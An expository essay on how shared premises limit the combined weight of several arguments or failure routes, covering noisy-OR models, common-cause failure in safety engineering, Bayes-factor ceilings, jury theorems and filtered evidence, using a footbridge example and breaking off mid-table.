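Leaks matter most to people who doubt the shared premise. Someone who gives the flood a probability of only 0.01, but accepts the 0.05 for each route without a flood, should give the bridge a 0.23 chance of destruction. Nearly all of that comes from the leak. If she left the leak out because it looked small beside 0.75, she would get 0.01.

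### The noisy-OR model

Modellers call the calculation inside each pair of square brackets a noisy-OR gate. It is a variant of the OR gate in logic, whose output is true whenever at least one input is true, but in the noisy version each cause that is present produces the effect only with some probability. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) calls it the most commonly used model of its kind and cites versions going back to a 1961 paper by I. J. Good.

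Henrion states two conditions for the model. Each cause must have some probability of being sufficient to produce the effect when it is the only one present, and that probability must not depend on which other causes are present. The second condition fails if one cause makes another more likely to be sufficient, as it would if scouring left the piers too weak to withstand a floating tree. When both conditions hold, the modeller needs one probability for each cause instead of one for each combination of causes, so ten causes require 10 numbers instead of 1,024.

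Noisy-OR models usually also have a leak. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) defines it as the probability that the effect is present when every cause in the model is absent, and treats it like another cause. The leak in the footbridge example is slightly different because it is the probability of the event when one particular premise is false. A fire that the engineer left off her list counts toward both leaks, but a boat that breaks loose on a calm day counts only toward the footbridge leak, because loose boats are already in her model.

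People who estimate these numbers can easily count the leak several times. Henrion's pathologist judged that an apple tree would put on late-season growth with probability 0.6 after a warm autumn and 0.8 after late pruning, with 0.1 for a tree that had neither. The 0.6 and 0.8 already include the growth that would have occurred anyway. Henrion therefore divides each cause's chance of failure by the leak's chance of failure before he multiplies:

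1 − 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × (0.2/0.9) = 0.91

The pathologist's own judgement for a tree with both causes was 0.9, so the model fitted well. Without the division, the answer would be 0.93. The double-counting grows with the number of causes, because each estimate includes the same 0.1.

In the footbridge example, the routes form one noisy-OR if there is a flood and a different one if there isn't. The route formula averages the two. A single noisy-OR with the marginal probabilities as its inputs would be the same as the independent calculation.

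Safety engineers sometimes make this mistake when they use noisy-OR to combine evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm with two pieces of evidence for its correctness. The engineers are 90% confident in a set of test results, but the results on their own give only 17% support to the claim that the algorithm is correct. They are 50% confident in a formal proof that would fully establish the claim. Noisy-OR combines these into 58% confidence in the claim, and would give the same figure if one person had checked both pieces of evidence carelessly.

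To look for such links, Hobbs and colleagues built an example safety case for a train control system, with 42 items of evidence, and labelled the items with details such as who approved them and when. Their program flagged an approver who had passed a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and when the program discounted her approvals, confidence in the top-level claim fell by 67.68%. That figure means little, since the safety case is only an example and the program set the size of the discount. But an ordinary check of a conventional safety case would not have shown that these reports shared an approver, because the case is a tree whose branches connect only through the claims above them.

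Other engineers deliberately set the leak to zero. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) does this in a noisy-OR for alternative arguments, on the grounds that someone with no confidence in any of the arguments has no confidence in the claim. This is reasonable because the model treats whatever is left over after confidence as uncertainty, not as belief that the claim is false. The result therefore resembles the lower bound from sufficient arguments. Reading it as a probability would imply that an untested system is certain to be unsafe.

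### Several shared premises

The route formula assumes that the routes are independent given a flood. The engineer has an obvious reason to doubt this: floods vary in size, and a large one makes all five routes more likely to succeed. Suppose each route succeeds in 25% of serious floods. The formula then gives a total probability of 0.305. But suppose the 25% is an average over two equally common kinds of flood, and each route succeeds in half of the large floods and none of the smaller ones. The total is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 0.194. The premise the routes actually share is a large flood, so the total cannot exceed the probability of one, which is 0.2.

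Henrion had a similar problem with his apple trees. The pathologist first said that weather records of cold spells influenced both cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage across the region. On reflection, he decided that the damage and the reports would still be related after he had seen the records. Henrion then added the missing variable, whether the region's trees had actually suffered from the cold, and the pathologist judged the damage and the reports to be conditionally independent. Henrion concludes, crediting Pearl, that a failure of conditional independence is useful because it points to a hidden variable.

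With several shared premises, the analyst lists every combination of true and false, applies the noisy-OR to the routes that remain possible in each combination, and averages the results:

P(at least one route succeeds) = sum over all combinations of P(combination) × P(at least one route succeeds | combination)

Suppose the council stops inspecting the bridge with probability 0.5, independently of whether there is a flood. The engineer draws up a new list of four routes. Two need only a flood. The third, slow corrosion, needs only a lack of inspections. In the fourth, a flood breaks a pier that an inspector would have had repaired, so it needs both. Each succeeds with probability 0.75 when its premises are true.

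| Flood | Inspections stop | Probability of combination | Possible routes | P(at least one succeeds) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.199 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.188 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.225 |
| No | No | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.612. The total can't exceed 0.7, the probability that at least one of the two premises is true. Treating the four routes as independent gives 0.740, which is too high.

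The third column should contain the probability of each combination, which the analyst can get by multiplying the probabilities of the premises only if the premises are independent. A council that stops inspections might also neglect its flood defences. If this raises the probability of the first combination from 0.2 to 0.3, while the overall probabilities of the flood and the end of inspections stay at 0.4 and 0.5, the total falls to 0.543.

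In the extreme case, one premise includes another. For example, seeking power includes pursuing goals over many steps, so the combination of the first without the second has a probability of zero. If an estimate's shared premises are agency and fast capability gain, it needs the same four rows as the bridge example, and a judgement about whether one premise makes the other more likely.

Each extra premise doubles the number of rows, but the analyst can have fewer rows by combining premises that have the same effect. Henrion's pathologist thought a tree showed the same symptoms whether it had suffered waterlogged soil, a hard winter or both, so Henrion replaced the two causes with a single variable for stress. A column headed "one or the other", like the one that covers specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in DeepMind's threat models, reduces the number of rows in the same way.

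### Bounds for unknown dependence

Sometimes the engineer knows the marginal probability of each route but has no idea how the routes depend on each other. She can still work out limits. The chance that at least one succeeds must be at least as high as the chance of the likeliest route, and it can't be higher than the sum of all their probabilities, or than 1:

largest of the P(route) ≤ P(at least one route succeeds) ≤ smaller of 1 and the sum of the P(route)

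These are the Boole-Fréchet bounds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) explains that George Boole had part of the result in 1854, and that Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can improve the bounds without information about the dependence.

If five routes each have a probability of 0.30, the total probability is 0.30 if they always succeed or fail together. It is 1 if their successes overlap so little that at least one route always succeeds. A range this wide is almost useless, but a little information can narrow it. If the engineer learns that all five routes need a flood, and that the flood has a probability of 0.4, the range shrinks to 0.30 to 0.40. This range holds even if large floods make all the routes more likely to succeed, because it doesn't assume that the routes are independent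 given a flood.

Knowing only the direction of the dependence also narrows the range. Ferson and colleagues give the example of parts with the same manufacturer and repair history, whose failures could only be positively dependent. This means they occur together at least as often as independent failures would. For two such events, assuming independence gives the highest possible chance that at least one occurs. The same upper limit applies to five routes if the chance that all five fail is at least as high as it would be under independence. For the footbridge, this gives a range of 0.30 to 0.83.

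Two routes can also be negatively correlated, and allowing for their shared premise then raises the estimated chance that at least one occurs. For example, the argument from human non-alignment is stronger if people succeed in giving AI systems the goals they intend, while the argument from competent non-aligned agents requires them to fail. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and each route has a probability of 0.5 in the case that favours it and zero in the other. Each route then has a marginal probability of 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 0.5, compared with 0.44 if the routes are treated as independent.

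When the probabilities are small, the bounds are often close enough to be useful. Ferson and colleagues give an example of three events with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, where the chance that at least one occurs is between 0.003 and 0.006. If a decision would be the same at either figure, the analyst doesn't need a more precise estimate.

A correlation coefficient is a good compromise between these bounds and a full model when there are only two events, because the marginal probabilities and correlation fix the chance that at least one occurs, but they don't fix it for five. The correlation between any two of the engineer's routes is 0.64, and the total is 0.40. Suppose instead that with probability 0.64 a single chance event, with a probability of 0.30, decides the outcome of all five routes, and that otherwise they are independent. Each route still has a probability of 0.30,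 and the correlation within each pair is still 0.64, but the total is 0.49 because these routes share no necessary premise. The engineer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether there is a ceiling on the total.

Ferson and colleagues also cover uncertain inputs. Suppose the engineer can only put the probability of a flood between 0.3 and 0.5, in the version of the example where each route can also succeed without one. P(S) appears twice in the formula for that version. If she finds the minimum using 0.3 for a flood and 0.5 for no flood, and the maximum using 0.5 and 0.7, she gets a range of 0.41 to 0.66. This range is too wide, because the two probabilities must sum to 1 and neither pair does. Rearranging the formula so that P(S) appears only once, as leak + P(S) × (0.999 − leak), gives the correct range of 0.46 to 0.61.

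### Safeguards and the beta factor

Dependence between routes usually makes the event less likely, but dependence between safeguards makes disaster more likely. Both results follow from one identity:

P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B)

Because P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B), anything that makes A and B occur together more often without changing their marginal probabilities must make it less likely that at least one of them occurs. For two of the engineer's flood routes, both sums are 0.60. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.51 and the probability that both succeed is 0.09. With the shared flood, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.225.

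One successful route is enough to destroy the bridge, so the relevant probability is that at least one succeeds, and dependence lowers it. For safeguards, the relevant probability is that all of them fail, and dependence raises it. Suppose that a barrier and an alarm keep people off a broken bridge, and that each fails with probability 0.30. People are in danger only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is 0.09. Now suppose that both devices need mains power and that a power cut has a probability of 0.4. If each device fails in 75% of power cuts, independently of the other, and never otherwise, the probability that both fail is 0.225. The same reasoning applies to safeguards on an AI system if one flaw could defeat them all.

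Nuclear engineers have long worked with this problem, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. They call it common-cause failure, and the simplest model of it is the beta-factor model, which divides the failure probability of each component into two parts. If Q is the total, a fraction β of it comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. For a group of n components,

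P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Suppose two emergency generators each fail to start on 1% of occasions, and β is 0.1. Contaminated fuel from a shared tank could be a common cause. If the failures were independent, both generators would fail with probability 0.0001. The model gives 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, roughly eleven times as much. A third generator would cut the independent figure to one in a million but leave the model's figure at about 0.001, because adding generators cannot reduce the probability that all of them fail below βQ.

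This floor is equivalent to the route formula's ceiling. If thirty years pass without a flood, all the engineer's routes fail, just as all the generators fail if the fuel is bad. The chance that all her routes fail is therefore at least 0.6, so the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 0.4.

In a report on how to assess lapses in plant performance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from experience that much of the risk from a lapse often comes from a greater potential for common-cause failure. Ferson and colleagues note that such failures can often outweigh random hardware failures.

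The beta-factor model is crude for groups of three or more components because it assumes that a common cause disables either the whole group or just one component. It can't represent bad fuel stopping two generators out of four, for example. The alpha-factor model has a separate ratio for each number of components that fail together, and O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted models. Analysts can base the ratios on the NRC's database of common-cause failures, but no similar database exists for the premises of arguments about unprecedented events.

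Analysts also have to decide which components belong in a group. NUREG/CR-5485, the commission's guidelines on common-cause failure, describes a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A later NRC report warns that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, and gives revised guidance on choosing groups. Putting too many components in one group is like marking every argument as dependent on a premise that only some of them need.

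Many disasters require both a route and a failure of the safeguards. Suppose someone will be hurt if the footbridge is destroyed and both the barrier and the alarm fail. If everything is independent, the probability is 0.83 for the five routes times 0.09 for the two safeguards, or 0.075. Correcting only for the shared flood lowers this to 0.036. Correcting for the shared power supply as well raises it to 0.090, which is above the original figure. If the flood cuts the power, the routes and the safeguards have the same common cause, and the probability rises to 0.22.

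## Calculating how far arguments with a shared premise should change a belief

The route formula gives the probability that something will happen. A council reading five arguments that its bridge is unsafe instead needs their joint Bayes factor, because the arguments are evidence about the bridge's present condition.

Suppose the council gives up on its faulty gauge and asks five engineers to do calculations instead. Each checks one way in which the bridge might be too weak, and all five use the same computer model of the bridge. The shared premise is that the computer model is sound, meaning accurate enough for the engineers' results to depend on the bridge's real strength. Let s be a councillor's credence that it is sound. She thinks this has nothing to do with whether the bridge is safe, and she makes three more assumptions:

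1. If the bridge is unsafe, every engineer will find a fault.
2. If the computer model is unsound, every engineer will find a fault even in a safe bridge, because the error makes any bridge look weak.
3. If the bridge is safe and the computer model is sound, each engineer will still find a fault with probability b, independently of the others, because the methods err on the side of caution.

Now n engineers do the calculations, and all of them report a fault. If the bridge is unsafe, the probability of this is 1. If the bridge is safe, it can happen in two ways. Either the computer model is unsound, which has a probability of 1 − s, or it is sound and all n engineers raise false alarms, which has a probability of s × bⁿ. The Bayes factor is therefore

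P(n faults | unsafe) / P(n faults | safe) = 1 / [(1 − s) + s bⁿ]

As n grows, bⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the factor approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − s).

The table uses s = 0.8, b = 0.5 and a prior credence of 10% that the bridge is unsafe. The last two columns show the result if the councillor works out the factor for one argument and multiplies by it again for each further argument.

| Number of arguments | Correct factor | Credence | Multiplied factor | Credence |
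|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 16% | 1.67 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 22% | 2.78 | 24% |
| 3 | 3.33 | 27% | 4.63 | 34% |
| 5 | 4.44 | 33% | 12.9 | 59% |
| 10 | 4.98 | 36% | 165 | 95% |

With these numbers, the factor cannot exceed 5, so no number of arguments can raise her credence above 36%. Multiplying the arguments' individual factors would make ten arguments look close to conclusive.

*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) uses this comparison to define independence. Two arguments are independent if the product of their separate effects equals the effect of the two together, and approximately independent if the difference is below some threshold. Two of the engineers' arguments might pass a loose threshold, since 2.78 is not far from 2.50, but all five together would not.

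### What the ceiling limits

The ceiling applies to the Bayes factor, so the highest probability someone can reach for the conclusion depends on her prior as well as on s. The person in the example is 80% sure of the shared premise, which limits the factor to 5. Because she started at 10%, she can't get past 36%. If she had started at 50%, the same factor could have taken her to 83%, which is more than s. Starting at 1% would have kept her below 5%. For routes, by contrast, the probability of the event can't exceed the probability of a necessary premise.

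The ceiling depends on how much doubt remains about the premise. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the doubt and doubles the ceiling from 5 to 10. At s = 0.99, the ceiling is 100.

The arguments also change the councillor's credence in the premise. An unsound computer model would certainly have produced five reports of faults, while a sound one would probably have cleared a safe bridge at least once. The five reports therefore raise her credence that the model is unsound from 20% to 66%.

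This makes it easy to put the wrong number into the formula. The correct input is her credence in the premise before she saw the arguments. If she has read all five and is still 80% sure that the computer model is sound, she must have started at about 97%, and her credence that the bridge is unsafe should now be about 64%, not 33%.

### DNA matches and prime numbers

Forensic scientists use the same formula under another name. A DNA match can be wrong because an unrelated person happens to have the same profile, or because the laboratory reports a match that does not exist, for example after mixing up two samples. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, argue that even a small probability of a false report can matter a great deal. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the Bayes factor is

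1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

where RMP is the probability of a random match and FPP the probability of a false positive. This is the engineers' formula with FPP in place of 1 − s and RMP in place of bⁿ.

Suppose a laboratory compares nine independent genetic markers, and an unrelated person has a one in ten chance of matching on each. The probability of a random match on all nine is one in a billion. But if the laboratory also reports a false match once in a thousand cases, the Bayes factor for a reported match is about 1,000 rather than a billion, and testing more markers will not raise it.

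A case from cryptography is even closer to the engineers' example. Many encryption systems need large prime numbers, and a common way to check a number is the Rabin-Miller test. A prime always passes. A number that is not prime passes each run with a probability of at most 1/4, so 64 runs should reduce the chance of accepting it to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But the computer running the test can also fail. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) estimates a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, after a month in ordinary memory, a stray error has changed one particular bit of the program, making it accept every number. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times the 2⁻¹²⁸ target. From the 21st run onwards, a number that is not prime is more likely to pass because of a memory error than by chance. Running the test more often does not reduce this risk, but memory that corrects its own errors mostly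 removes it.

### Jurors who share their evidence

The engineers' formula assumes that a true claim always produces the arguments. Dietrich and List prove a similar result for juries without that assumption. In their model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence they share, as in the network for the faulty gauge, so the votes are independent once that evidence is known.

They also assume that the jurors are competent, but they define competence by the evidence rather than the truth. Every possible body of evidence has an ideal vote, which is the vote a perfect interpreter would cast without knowing the truth. Each juror casts the ideal vote with a probability above 1/2. This probability can vary with the evidence. For example, it might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing.

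The ideal vote can still be wrong when the evidence is what Dietrich and List call misleading. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the best available reading of the evidence is that this person was there.

Their theorem has two parts. As the jury grows:

1. The probability that the majority casts the ideal vote approaches 1.
2. The probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

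Adding jurors cancels out mistakes in reading the evidence, but it does nothing about a fault in the evidence itself.

Suppose the evidence points to the truth 90% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.7. A single juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The second term covers cases where the evidence is misleading but the juror misreads it and so reaches the right verdict. The table compares this jury with one whose members are also right 66% of the time but vote independently given the truth, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

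| Jurors | Majority correct, shared evidence | Majority correct, independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.732 |
| 11 | 0.837 | 0.868 |
| 51 | 0.899 | 0.991 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 1.000 |

For three jurors, the models' results differ very little, so a few small juries couldn't show which model was right. The difference becomes serious only when someone relies on a large number of jurors.

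The theorem also limits what an observer should believe after hearing the verdict. However many jurors vote "guilty", the Bayes factor in favour of guilt can't exceed

P(evidence points to guilt | guilty) / P(evidence points to guilt | innocent)

which is 0.9/0.1, or 9, in this case. For the engineers, the two probabilities are 1 and 1 − s, which gives the ceiling of 1/(1 − s) again. An observer who starts at 50% can reach 90% and no more. If the court requires 95% before it will convict, it can never convict this defendant on the strength of the votes. Dietrich and List point out that in such a case even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

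Two features of the model make it useful well beyond courtrooms. Jurors can notice different things, as long as everything they use comes from the same body of evidence. The truth also doesn't have to cause the evidence. If a defendant bought a gun two days before a murder, the murder can't have caused the purchase, but the theorem still holds provided the jurors learn about the murder only through evidence of this kind. AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion may fit the model. If the experts in a survey have all read the same arguments about AI, surveying more of them will show more accurately how a good reader would judge those arguments, but it can't show whether the arguments are misleading.

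### Why earlier models still reached certainty

People had studied juries with correlated votes for decades before 2004, and their models generally kept Condorcet's conclusion that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows. Some models had opinion leaders whom other jurors copied, and others had schools of thought that influenced many jurors at once. Dietrich and List explain that in both kinds of model an arrow still runs from the truth to each vote, so there is no limit on the total evidence available to the jury. As long as the votes aren't too strongly dependent, the probability still approaches 1, but more slowly.

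Suppose a jury consists of married couples who always vote alike. A hundred jurors are then only as reliable as 50 independent ones, but each new couple still adds independent evidence, and a large enough jury of couples is almost certain to be right.

It would be natural to guess that the models with a lower limit are the ones with stronger correlation. The numbers suggest otherwise. In the shared-evidence case above, the correlation between any two jurors' being right is only about 0.06, while each husband and wife have a correlation of 1. But the average over all pairs of jurors in the jury of couples is about 0.01 for a hundred jurors, and it keeps falling as the jury grows, because almost all pairs are strangers. With shared evidence, it stays at 0.06 for ever. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general result of this kind: with a suitable voting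 rule, a large population will converge on the correct answer despite considerable correlation, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and dividing it by their spreads gives the correlation.)

Holding all the common causes fixed would make jurors' votes independent, but it would make another premise of Condorcet's theorem less plausible, that each juror is competent, meaning right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several common causes besides evidence, including a shared language, shared methods, and heat or noise in the room. Among cases with, say, an honest-looking witness who is lying, jurors will usually be wrong. The more facts are held fixed, the more plausible independence becomes and the less plausible competence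 becomes. The entry concludes that huge groups are not infallible, and suggests that philosophers might treat theorems that imply otherwise as arguments against their own premises.

### When agreement lowers confidence

In the models so far, another argument on the same side may add almost no support for the conclusion, but it never reduces that support. Gunn and colleagues show that it can, using the example of police line-ups in which every witness picks out the suspect.

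Their error rates come from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52% of witnesses identified him. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway, and dividing this among the six people in the line-up gives an innocent suspect a 13.3% chance of being the one. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and that each witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect with probability 0.9 whether or not he is guilty. With a prior of 50%, their formula gives these results:

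| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt | If no line-ups were biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 80% |
| 2 | 91% | 94% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 59% | over 99.99% |

Confidence in guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, it peaks at five, and ten witnesses still provide less evidence of guilt than three.

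At a fair line-up, each witness has a 52% chance of recognising a guilty suspect, so all ten identify him in only about one in 700 line-ups. At a biased line-up, all ten agree about a third of the time. Bias is rare, but after ten identifications it is a more likely explanation than a fair line-up with a guilty suspect. Identifications from a biased line-up give no information about guilt.

We can see exactly when this happens by relaxing the first two assumptions about the engineers. Let a be the probability that each argument appears if the claim is true and the premise is sound, and u the probability that it appears if the premise is unsound, whether or not the claim is true. The Bayes factor for n arguments out of n becomes

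[s aⁿ + (1 − s) uⁿ] / [s bⁿ + (1 − s) uⁿ]

Suppose that b is smaller than a, so that the arguments favour the claim when the premise is sound. There are three possibilities:

- If u equals a, the factor has a ceiling of 1/(1 − s), as in the original example.
- If u is greater than a, the factor eventually falls back to 1, because agreement is a sign that the premise is unsound.
- If u is less than a, the factor grows without limit, because agreement is a sign that the premise is sound. Bovens and Hartmann's instrument, which gives random readings when it is unreliable, belongs here.

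For the line-up, u is 0.9 and a is 0.52. The same effect appears in the bridge example if each calculation would find a fault in half of unsafe bridges and a tenth of safe ones when the computer model is sound, but in every bridge when it is unsound. With s = 0.8 and a prior of 10%, one report of a fault raises the councillor's credence to 19%. If four more engineers do the calculations and all find a fault too, her credence drops to 11%, because she should have expected some of them to find nothing if the model were sound.

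The statistics blog post *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince* calls the mathematics interesting but objects to applying it to real line-ups, for which the paper has no data. The objection is partly fair. The witnesses' error rates come from experiments, but Gunn and colleagues assumed the 1% rate of bias and the 90% chance that a biased witness picks the suspect. Those two assumptions determine the peak's position and height, but the fall after the peak doesn't depend on the exact rate of bias. One reader of the post argued that bias doesn't require a mistake by the police, since a single conspicuous feature, such as blond hair, could lead every witness to pick the same person.

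The post also doubts that the chance of the witnesses being right could fall to that of a random guess. That result depends on the assumption that a biased line-up reveals nothing. Gunn and colleagues discuss what happens without this assumption in another example, where a laboratory test shows whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy but is unreliable if the clay is contaminated. If the test can still distinguish slightly between the two origins when the clay is contaminated, confidence first falls and then rises again towards certainty as results accumulate, because many results from even a poor test are informative together.

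Gunn and colleagues also find a sound statistical basis for a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges condemned. A reader of the blog post disputed the history, saying people generally take the passage to mean that a court should remain open to new evidence. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that 23 judges who talk to one another are far from the independent witnesses in the model.

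### Arguments from people who went looking for them

In all these formulas, b is the probability that an argument would turn up even if the claim were false. When someone presents an argument, b depends on how they found it. Someone who looks for arguments for one side will find some whether or not that side is right, so the fact that they have some is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose the five engineers work for a company that hopes to build the council a new bridge. Each tries four versions of the calculation and sends in a report if any version shows a fault. If the bridge is safe and the computer model is sound, each version shows a fault with probability 0.5. If the versions are also independent, the probability that at least one shows a fault is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Replacing b with this probability reduces the joint factor of the five reports from 4.4 to 1.3, and the councillor's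 credence from 33% to 12%.

The limit is still 5, because it depends only on s, but it would now take 54 reports to provide as much support as the original five. One-sided search therefore slows the approach to the limit without changing it, as the married couples on the jury did. But if the search is so thorough that it always succeeds, b is 1 and the Bayes factor is also 1, however many arguments there are.

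Searching does less to weaken an argument that would be hard to find if the claim were false. If a safe bridge would produce a certain kind of evidence only one time in a thousand, four attempts to find it raise the probability to about four in a thousand, which is still low. A genuine photograph of a broken pier is good evidence that the bridge is unsafe, even when it comes from the company that wants the contract.

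The listener also has to consider what the person did not present. Suppose a consultant runs tests that each give a worrying result with probability 0.5 on an unsafe bridge and 0.25 on a safe one. He mentions five worrying results. If he ran only five tests, the Bayes factor is 2⁵, or 32, in favour of the bridge being unsafe. If he ran twenty and kept quiet about the other fifteen, the factor is

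2⁵ × (0.5/0.75)¹⁵ ≈ 0.07

so the results are strong evidence that the bridge is safe. Five is the number of worrying results to expect from a safe bridge, while an unsafe one should have given about ten. The factor drops below 1 once he has run 14 tests. A councillor who doesn't know how many he ran has to average over the possibilities, and should probably just ask him.

More often nobody can count the failed attempts, and the listener has to judge how good a case the person could have made whether or not the conclusion was true. One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* applies this to a clever arguer who has decided to claim that a diamond is in box A rather than box B. If the two boxes start out equally likely, the listener should end up at 50% when the case for box A is about as strong as she expected from him, and above 50% only when it is stronger.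 Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* concludes that mediocre arguments from a brilliant friend should count against his view. His holding the view is still evidence for it, but if he has thought hard about the question and these are his best arguments, good ones probably don't exist.

A weak case for a claim is evidence against the claim only if the person making it would have found and used a stronger one had it existed. A friend who has spent five minutes on the question, or who leaves out his best argument because it is too technical, gives the listener much less reason to lower her credence in the claim.

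### Counting arguments with independent premises

Discovering a valid argument should not change an ideal Bayesian's credences, because it is a necessary truth that the conclusion follows from the premises, and she already gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. In *Counting up arguments*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) avoids this problem by treating the discovery as if it were ordinary evidence.

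He considers m arguments for a conclusion and n arguments against it, and picks out the controversial premise in each. If an argument has several, he joins them into a single premise with "and". Before the arguments appear, the conclusion and all the premises are independent, and each has a probability of 1/2. Discovering an argument for the conclusion means learning that if its premise is true, so is the conclusion. This rules out only the case where the premise is true and the conclusion false.

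If the conclusion is false, the m statements in its favour can all hold only if their m premises are all false, which has a probability of (1/2)ᵐ. If the conclusion is true, the n premises on the other side must all be false, which has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ. The probability of the conclusion, given all the arguments, is therefore

2ᵐ / (2ᵐ + 2ⁿ)

Only the difference between m and n matters. Three arguments for a conclusion and one against it give it a probability of 80%, four against one give 89%, and ten against two give 99.6%. As an example of four against one, Pruss suggests the debate about God, with the cosmological, design, religious experience and moral arguments on one side and the argument from evil on the other.

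Each argument here has a Bayes factor of 2, and there is no ceiling on their combined support, because every argument has a premise of its own. Pruss calls this a toy model and says that dependent premises would need a more careful calculation. If all ten arguments on one side shared the same controversial premise, they would rule out only the cases that a single argument rules out. That side would then have the equivalent of one argument against the other side's two, and the probability of its conclusion would be 33%.

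The engineers' formula also applies when arguments share only some of their premises, with b as the probability that an argument's own premise is false. Suppose that each of five arguments depends on a shared premise, with a probability of 0.8, and a premise of its own, with a probability of 0.5, so that both are true with a probability of 0.4. Treating the five joined premises as independent gives a Bayes factor of 1/0.6⁵, or 12.9, which is the figure the councillor got by multiplying. But if the conclusion is false, all five statements hold whenever the shared premise is false, and when it is true they all hold only if the five separate premises are all false. The correct factor is therefore 1/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵), or 4.4, as before.

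The two models therefore give the same numbers but treat different things as evidence. Pruss's listener learns which conclusions follow from which premises, so it doesn't matter who found the argument or how hard they looked, whereas the councillor learns that certain reports exist, so how people searched for them matters. Pruss's version suits a list of valid arguments whose premises the reader can assess. Even then, a one-sided search can distort the count, since people who look only for arguments in favour will make m large and leave n small.

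His model also implies that discovering a valid argument always makes its premise less probable, which may seem odd. With one argument for the conclusion and none against it, the conclusion rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the premise falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The premise falls further if the conclusion was improbable to begin with. If the conclusion's prior is 10%, the argument raises it only to 18%, while the premise drops from 50% to 9%. People often react this way to a valid argument for something they find incredible, deciding that one of its premises must be wrong. But this is reasonable only if they had not already considered what the premise implied when they gave it a probability of 50%.

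## Judging what one more argument adds

A second argument can cost a lot to produce. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions a safety-critical system on the Paris RER railway, with about 20,000 lines of code, on which engineers spent 100 person-years of safety assurance. Before paying for another argument, engineers would want to know how much confidence it would add, which depends largely on whether it would fail in the same circumstances as the arguments they already have.

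### Two argument legs

Engineers who give several arguments for the same safety claim call each one an argument leg. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's account, a leg consists of evidence, the assumptions that make the evidence relevant, and the claim. Suppose the claim is that a reactor's protection software fails less than once per 1,000 times the reactor needs it. One leg could use testing. If the software handles 4,603 simulated emergencies without failing, engineers can be 99% confident in the claim, assuming the simulations are statistically independent and representative of real emergencies. Another leg could use a mathematical proof that the software meets its formal specification. This leg assumes that the specification correctly describes what the reactor needs.

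A leg can leave two kinds of doubt. Let α be the probability that the claim is false despite favourable evidence and true assumptions, and let p be the probability that the assumptions are false. If we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

doubt after one leg = α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 10%, the doubt is 19%, so the engineers' confidence in the claim is 81%. Further testing would reduce α but not p, so it could never raise their confidence above 90%.

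Now suppose they add a second leg with the same two figures, and let f be the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood make another pessimistic assumption, that two sound legs give no more confidence than one. The formula becomes

doubt after two legs = α(1 − f) + f

The middle column of the table gives their results. The last column gives the results if, instead of their second pessimistic assumption, misleading evidence in one leg is independent of misleading evidence in the other. Two sound legs then leave a doubt of only α².

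| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence, if two sound legs count as one | Confidence, if the evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 96.4% |
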